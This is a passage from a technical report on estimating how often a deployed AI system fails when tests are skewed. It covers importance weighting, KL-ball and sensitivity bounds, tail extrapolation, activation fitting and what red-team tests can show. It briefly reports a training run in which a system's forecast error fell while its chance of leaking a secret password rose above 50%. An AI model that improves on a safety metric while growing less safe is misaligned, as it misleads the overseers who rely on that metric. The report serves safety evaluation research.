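A relative error of 10% requires ms = 100, or about 100 hazardous requests in the logs. If hazardous requests make up 0.01% of messages, the logs must contain a million messages. A 95% margin of error of 10% requires nearly four million.

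With only 10,000 logged messages, the estimated failure rate is roughly 1 in 100,000 plus another 1 in 100,000 for every hazardous request in the logs. The logs have a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimate is then about half the true rate. The estimate is unbiased over repeated samples of logs, but all 2,000 hazardous tests share the same error in their weight, so running more tests does not reduce it.

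If p(x) is the probability of failure on input x, using m logged messages adds a standard error of √(Var_P(p(x))/m) to the failure rate, which is about 0.001/√m here. With 10,000 messages, this error is 1 in 100,000, twice the 0.5 in 100,000 from the tests. The two errors are equal at about 40,000 messages, and at a million the error from the logs falls to 0.1 in 100,000.

Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, find a similar pattern when they train a predictor with estimated weights. With enough data to estimate the weights, the predictor learns as fast as standard methods do without a shift. With less data, the error in the weights dominates. They study a shift in outputs instead of inputs. Their guarantee limits the absolute error of the weights, and an absolute error of 0.001 would be negligible for chat but twice the weight of a hazardous request.

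Importance weighting reduces the number of times an evaluator must run the AI system more than it reduces the number of logged messages needed. To get a standard error of 0.1 in 100,000 by replay, the evaluator would have to run the system on 20 million messages. Estimating the weights precisely enough for the same standard error takes a million messages, without running the system on them. Weighting needs 20 times fewer messages because even hazardous requests usually don't cause a failure. If the system always failed on certain inputs and never on others, weighting would need as many logged messages as replay.

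These figures also depend on hazardous requests arriving independently and on the evaluator being able to recognise them. If the requests came in groups of ten, each group from one user, a million messages would contain only about ten groups, and the relative error would be about 32%. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000, it would flag about 1,000 ordinary messages along with the 100 hazardous requests. Unless someone checked the flagged messages, the estimated share would be about 11 times the true share.

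### Clipping large weights

Evaluators sometimes clip the weights, replacing every weight above a limit c with c. They do this because a few huge weights can dominate an estimate, and huge estimated weights are often wrong. After clipping, no single failure can add more than c/n to the plain estimate.

If the original weights were right, the identity at the start of this section shows that clipping them at c makes the expected estimate μ times the average of min(w, c)/w over failures. Clipping can therefore only lower the plain estimate. For an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system is safe, underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. The large weights that clipping reduces also belong to the inputs that the tests underrepresent.

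In the running example, a limit of 1 reduces the weight on chat from 2.475 to 1. The plain estimate stays at 2 in 100,000, because no chat failed. If one had failed, the estimate would be 12 in 100,000 with clipping and nearly 27 without it. The self-normalised estimate rises from 2 to 4.9 in 100,000 even with no chat failures, because clipping removes more than half of the total weight.

An evaluator who knows the true weights can calculate the largest failure rate that clipping could remove from the estimate. It is the average over all tests of w − c, counted as zero where w is below c. Here it is 0.4 × 1.475, or 59% of deployment. Without any assumption about the clipped inputs, the evaluator can keep this below 1 in 100,000 only by choosing a limit that removes less than 1 in 100,000 of deployment.

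Xu and colleagues can disregard very large weights because these barely affect their bound on a predictor's average error. In their example, each input is a positive number x with weight x, and inputs with weights above log n make up (1 + log n)/n of deployment. With 10,000 tests, that is about 0.1% of deployment, which hardly matters for average accuracy but is about 50 times the failure rate in the running example.

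### Worst cases within a KL ball

When the weights are uncertain, an evaluator can also report the highest failure rate among all distributions within some KL divergence of P̂. This set is called a KL ball, and the allowed divergence is its radius. The evaluator doesn't have to specify how the weights might be wrong, and the calculation takes little computation because the worst case has the two-outcome form.

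With a radius of 0.01 nats and a calculated rate of 2 in 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 258 in 100,000. This range allows for changes in the system's behaviour as well as in the mix of inputs. If the evaluator assumes that each kind of input keeps its failure rate, the upper limit falls to 39 in 100,000, which occurs when 0.38% of requests in deployment are hazardous. The lower limit is still almost zero.

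Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, studied the same problem for events such as extreme winds and insurance losses. A KL ball of any radius around a commonly used distribution typically contains distributions with infinite mean or variance. They call the resulting worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting", and recommend Rényi balls of order above 1, whose worst cases have heavier tails than the original distribution, but not absurdly so. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, does not solve the problem. Birghila and colleagues show that with this distance, the worst-case tail for heavy-tailed distributions decays at a rate that doesn't depend on the original tail.

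A KL ball can be informative if its radius is small enough. With three kinds of input and a million logged messages, standard large-sample theory gives a radius of about 3 millionths of a nat at 95% confidence. The logged shares are the first argument of the KL divergence here. This radius allows a hazardous share between about 0.0077% and 0.0127%, and a failure rate between roughly 1.8 and 2.3 in 100,000.

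But three kinds of input describe real use very coarsely. With 10,000 kinds, the same million messages would give a radius of about 0.005 nats. If one kind contained all the failures and nothing else, their true rate could then be as high as about 0.5%.

### Limits on the ratio itself

Because the maximum ratio controls relative error, the evaluator can assume a limit on it directly. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023), a paper on medical and social research, defines the usual assumption, which is that the ratio of each ideal weight to the estimated one lies between 1/Λ and Λ, for some Λ of at least 1.

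Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) explain why researchers need sensitivity analysis in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. Observational studies had suggested that beta carotene, a vitamin supplement, protects against lung cancer. A large randomised trial then found 18% more lung cancer among men who took it. The observational studies had probably not adjusted enough for the fact that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

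Zhao and colleagues place a limit of Λ on the error in the odds that a person's data are observed, and calculate the range of estimates possible within that limit. To find the highest normalised estimate, the analyst raises the weights on the largest outcomes as far as Λ allows and lowers the rest. For a failure rate, the analyst raises the weights on failures and lowers all the others. The analyst then repeats the calculation on many resampled datasets to account for sampling error.

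In the running example with Λ = 2, the plain estimate could range from 1 to 4 in 100,000 and the normalised estimate from 0.5 to 8. Adding sampling error widens the normalised range to roughly 0.3 to 12 in 100,000, though the method relies on large samples and the example has only four tool-use failures.

Huang and Pimentel (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds*, object that such ranges are often extremely wide, and that Λ depends on the single worst weight, which is hard to judge. They instead limit how much the variance of the true weights could exceed that of the estimated ones. This can give a narrower range for ordinary outcomes, but it gives a wider one for rare failures, because the possible error grows with the spread of outcomes in the tests, where 2% of results are failures. Even if the true weights had only 1%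 more variance, the failure rate could be as high as 1.7%.

The following table compares the ranges for the estimate of 2 in 100,000, leaving out sampling error.

| What the evaluator assumes | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Weights on failures are within a factor of 2 (plain estimator) | 1 to 4 |
| All weights are within a factor of 2 (normalised estimator) | 0.5 to 8 |
| Input mix is within 0.01 nats, with known behaviour on each kind | almost 0 to 39 |
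| Inputs and outcomes together are within 0.01 nats | 0 to 258 |
| True weights have at most 1% more variance | 0 to 1,700 |

Other researchers narrow the range with assumptions about how the outcome is distributed. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) shows that assuming a normal distribution helps substantially and that weaker assumptions about shape help less. These assumptions don't help when the outcome is a failure that either happens or doesn't, because its distribution has no shape to restrict.

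The limit on the ratio gives the narrowest ranges in the table, but the evaluator has to justify the choice of Λ. The evaluator can instead ask how large Λ would have to be to change the decision, as Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did for smoking in 1959. They calculated that a genetic predisposition could account for the link with lung cancer only if it were nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If a developer would accept a failure rate of up to 10 in 100,000, the weights on failures would have to be five times too low before the plain estimate of 2 in 100,000 led to the wrong decision. For the normalised estimate, it would be enough if the weights could each be wrong by a factor of about 2.2.

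Whether a fivefold error is plausible depends on which features the weights leave out. Huang and Pimentel suggest using the observed features to judge how much an unobserved one might matter. In the running example, an evaluator who matches only the share of tool-using tasks gives hazardous requests a weight 3,300 times too high. If an unobserved feature could make a weight too low by the same factor, the upper limit for the plain estimate would be 6.6%.

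## What a fitted model can say about failures absent from the tests

Even with exact weights, the estimate of 2 in 100,000 includes no failures from ordinary chat, because none of the 4,000 chats in the tests failed. Chat makes up almost 99% of deployment, so chat failures too rare to show up in 4,000 tests could still outnumber all other failures. A fitted model can produce a chat failure rate above zero, but much of that figure may come from the model's assumed form rather than the tests.

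### Zero failures in 4,000 chats

If each chat fails with probability p, the chance that 4,000 independent chats contain no failure is (1 − p)^4,000, or about exp(−4,000p). This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/4,000, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that chat fails less than 75 times in 100,000, a bound known as the rule of three. Weighted by chat's share of deployment, these failures could raise the estimate of 2 in 100,000 by up to 74 in 100,000. The evaluator would need nearly 300,000 chats without a failure to bring that possible increase below 1 in 100,000.

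The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, recommends sampling many answers to each prompt, because AI systems that score similarly on one to three answers per prompt can fail at quite different rates over many answers. But Broadwater warns that answers may be correlated, which makes the usual margins of error too narrow. If the 4,000 chats were ten answers to each of 400 prompts, and the prompt alone determined whether the AI system failed, the limit would be ten times higher, at 3/400.

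A fitted model can lower the limit by linking the failure rate on chat to the rate on inputs that do fail. Suppose the family assumes that chat fails at one tenth of the rate for tool-using tasks. The 4,000 chats then count as 400 more tool-using tasks, added to the 4,000 tested. With four failures on tool-using tasks, the fitted rate is 4/4,400, or 0.091%, for tool-using tasks and 0.0091% for chat. The table compares this result with those from other assumptions, in failures per 100,000 deployment inputs.

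| Assumed failure rate for chat | Estimate for all inputs | 95% upper limit on chat's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to other inputs | 2.0 | 74 |
| 1/10 of the rate for tool-using tasks | 10.9 | 21 |
| 1/100 of it | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1/1,000 of it | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The last assumption reduces the limit more than 300-fold, but the tests hardly support it over the others. The observed results are only about 1.5 times as probable with a ratio of 1/1,000 as with 1/10. An evaluator who chose 1/1,000 would need a reason beyond the tests, such as knowing that nearly all failures involve deleting files, which the AI system can't do in ordinary chat.

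### A close fit with a wrong tail

Tests provide more information for fitting a model when each one produces a number instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose a grader scores every response for how close it came to causing harm, and a response counts as a failure if its score is more than five standard deviations above the mean. The scores follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the evaluator fits a normal distribution to them.

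The minimum-KL normal fit has the same mean and variance as the scores. For a logistic distribution with scale 1, the variance is π²/3 and the entropy is exactly 2 nats, so the divergence is

½ log(2πe · π²/3) − 2 = 0.0144 nats

This is a close fit by most standards, and it is good near the middle of the distribution.

| Standard deviations above the mean | True chance of a higher score | Chance under the normal fit | Understated by a factor of |
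|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.43% | 0.13% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 71 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 22 |
| 5 | 11.5 in 100,000 | 0.029 in 100,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 1.9 in 100,000 | 0.0001 in 100,000 | 19,000 |

The 400-fold error at five standard deviations would remain even with more tests, because the fitted normal distribution already has the right mean and variance and has no other parameters to adjust. It would also remain with exact importance weights, because the weighted fit converges to this same distribution.

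### What a goodness-of-fit test can detect

An evaluator with 1,000 scores would probably notice this mistake. Excess kurtosis, the usual measure of tail weight, is 0 for a normal distribution and 1.2 for a logistic one. Its standard error in a sample of 1,000 normal scores is √(24/1,000), or about 0.15, so a value near 1.2 would be very strong evidence against the normal fit. The p-value of the best test for telling the two distributions apart falls roughly as exp(−0.0144n), where n is the number of scores, and reaches 1% at about 320 scores.

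The test works because the two distributions also differ where there are plenty of scores. Suppose instead that the scores are normal, except that one input in 8,700 is of an unusual kind that always scores above five standard deviations. The failure rate is again 11.5 in 100,000, and the normal fit again understates it about 400-fold. But the divergence can now be as small as 0.0006 nats, and 1,000 tests have only an 11% chance of including an unusual input. Otherwise, the scores are an ordinary sample from a normal distribution. No goodness-of-fit test with a 5% false-alarm rate could therefore detect the problem more than 15% of the time. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 26,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual input.

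Rejecting the normal fit also doesn't show which distribution should replace it. Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis as the logistic and looks very similar. At five standard deviations their failure rates are fairly similar, 15 in 100,000 for the t distribution and 11.5 for the logistic, but at ten the t distribution's rate is 47 times higher.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that a small KL divergence between tests and deployment limits the highest scores no better than it limits a rare failure rate. The proof uses test scores that follow an exponential distribution and deployment scores that follow the same distribution, except for a few inputs with much higher scores. For example, with two such inputs per million, the divergence can be below 0.00004 nats while at least 2 in a million deployment inputs exceed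 a score that only one in 22 billion test inputs would exceed.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Most scores provide little information about the tail, so a natural alternative is to fit only the highest ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the AI system responds with the harmful behaviour. This can be far below 1% for a query that produced no harmful response in testing.
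2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to scores too rare to appear in the tests.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, the largest value approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and Jones and colleagues use this to argue that log S should be nearly straight in the tail. The logistic distribution has such a tail, so a line through its top scores would give about the right answer at five standard deviations, apart from noise. If the scores were normally distributed, the line would overestimate the risk.

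In the running example, suppose the evaluator can measure each chat's probability of failure, p. On the fitted line, one chat in 400 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 4,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. The value of −log p therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as chats become ten times rarer. Extending the line assumes that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, so one chat in 40,000 would have a failure probability above 0.2%, and one in 400,000 above 1.7%.

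Averaged over all chats, this gives a failure rate of about 0.03 in 100,000, less than 1/2,000 of the limit from the rule of three. Over 90% of the estimate comes from chats beyond the one-in-4,000 level, where the tests contain almost no data. The estimate is also sensitive to the slope. If one chat in 4,000 had a failure probability above one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimated rate would be 11 times higher.

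Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI system write 100,000 queries about each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against the rest. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, as in the logistic example.

The most relevant test for failure rates was to forecast how often a query would have more than a set probability, such as 50%, of producing a keyword from the harmful answer. They included only cases too rare to expect even once in the test set. The typical error was a factor of about 7 with 100 test queries and 6 with 1,000. For the normal fit it was a factor of about 2,000 with 100 queries and 11,000 with 1,000. (The normal fit may look worse with more queries partly because only rarer cases then qualified.)

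The method also forecast the failure probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with 230 for the normal fit. It underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

This is strong evidence for fitting the tail separately, but the conditions were favourable. The same procedure generated the test queries and the held-out queries, so there was no shift between tests and deployment. The held-out sets were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Most experiments measured the probability of a specific answer or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

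An evaluator with skewed tests can use the method within one kind of input, such as chat, where every test has the same weight. Schwarzer and Niekum also give a rule for combining kinds. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the tests, the evaluator can extend the line as if deployment had ρ times as many inputs. In the running example no weight exceeds 2.475, so to forecast for a million deployment inputs, the evaluator would use the line's value at 2.475 million. This corrects for the shift but not for errors in the line.

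### When the tests miss a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the errors in forecasts from the top scores. One source is chance variation in which scores the tests include. The method treats the highest of M test scores as a one-in-(M + 1) score, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity, and the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores and an exactly straight tail, a forecast for 100 times as many inputs would on average be right for a deployment 4.6 times that size.

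Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The noise and the curvature are both smaller problems than a kind of failure missing from the tests, which can make the forecast far too low.

Suppose one chat in 20,000 contains a phrase that always makes the AI system fail. The system would then fail in at least 5 of every 100,000 chats, but 82% of test sets with 4,000 chats would not include the phrase. The line fitted to such a test set would still give a rate of 0.03 in 100,000. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that fitting more scores, correcting for the noise or using a more flexible tail distribution would not help, because none of these adds information about failures of a kind missing from the tests.

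*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the same kind of analysis and calls over-prediction the typical case. Overestimating a risk is usually the safer mistake, but Schwarzer and Niekum found serious under-prediction on real prompts. They took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic in the dataset and measured the probability that an AI system would begin its answer with an offensive word. They made forecasts from 44 prompts for eleven AI systems with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each system's forecast was worst, the median forecast for the highest probability was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger systems.

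Those factors describe the worst deployment sizes and very small test sets. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for one AI system, each time for ten times as many prompts as in the tests. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't assume the error will be in the safe direction, even after checking the method on the same score at a different scale.

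One proposal is to train the AI system itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. But the system can become less safe even as the forecast improves. In one run without safeguards, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare failures, so it can't improve the forecast for a kind of failure that nobody has collected examples of.

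### Fitting the AI system's internal activations

Another way to estimate the rate of failures absent from the tests is to fit a distribution to the numbers inside the AI system. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first on inputs drawn at random from eight artificial distributions. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs.

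The simpler of the two fitted methods treats the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as normally distributed. The other splits each run's activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This gives the right rate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

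The table converts their average squared errors into typical factors by which the estimates missed the true rates.

| Method | One-layer system | Four-layer system |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Normal fit to the gap in scores | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, changing each input token independently | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, changing tokens jointly | 6 | 5 |

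The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same rate. Recombining activations added information, but importance sampling, which finds inputs that produce the token, was more accurate on average. Many more runs helped the recombination method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the false assumption of independence.

Fitted methods could still be useful where nobody can find a failing input. For example, if an AI system computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash would be infeasible, but we could estimate the probability of that hash very well by treating the outputs as random. This assumption comes from knowing how the system works, which is a much better reason to trust an extrapolation than a good fit to ordinary inputs.

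All the errors in the table were calculated after a correction that an evaluator could not make in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates of other tokens, partly because some methods often estimated exactly zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have these true rates for a real system. They compared the methods using an error measure that allows estimates of zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

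Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that moves gradually through activation space towards the target token, using a fitted distribution to keep the activations realistic. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer systems and nearly tied with it on the two-layer system. Recombining activations could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate rare events. That may suit a cautious evaluator, but the overestimation comes from a wrong assumption, which might produce underestimates in another system.

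### What a clean test can establish

Without an extrapolation, the evaluator's only evidence is that the tests produced no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong this evidence is, extending a result from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). If an AI system fails on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Tests of this size are therefore quite informative about common failures.

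A test with no failures provides very little evidence about the rate of rare failures. Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark of harmful requests, a result with no failures is 14 times as probable under a rate of 0.5% as under 1%. It is only 1.003 times as probable under a rate of 0.5 in 100,000 as under 1 in 100,000. At these last two rates, a single failure is much stronger evidence, because it is nearly twice as probable under the higher rate.

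When one possible failure rate is twice another, even 100,000 prompts without a failure favour the lower rate by at least a factor of two only if the higher rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. In the running example, we would need about 230,000 chats without a failure to favour a chat failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over 2 in 100,000 by a factor of ten.

Kaur recommends attacks that succeed much more often against an unsafe system than against a safe one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe system and 10% against the safe one, and that their failure rates on ordinary prompts are 0.1% and 0.05%. One unsuccessful attack would then be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. This evidence helps the evaluator judge which kind of system they have, but they still need weights to estimate how often it fails in deployment.

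Extrapolation can therefore narrow the range far more than a test with no failures can, but only if the tail continues as assumed. The studies that checked extrapolated rates against counts used artificial inputs, AI-written queries, or real prompts with a score based on one word. Most of Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolated rates of insecure code were fairly close to direct counts, but each was for a known failure on a fixed task. None of these studies compared an extrapolated rate with failures counted after a release.

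A developer with logs could make that comparison for fairly rare failures. Going from 4,000 chats to a rate of 1 in 100,000 is a 25-fold extrapolation, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The developer could fit the line to 4,000 logged chats and replay a few hundred thousand others to check it. For failures too rare to measure by replay, the evaluator would have to decide how much to trust the line without that check.
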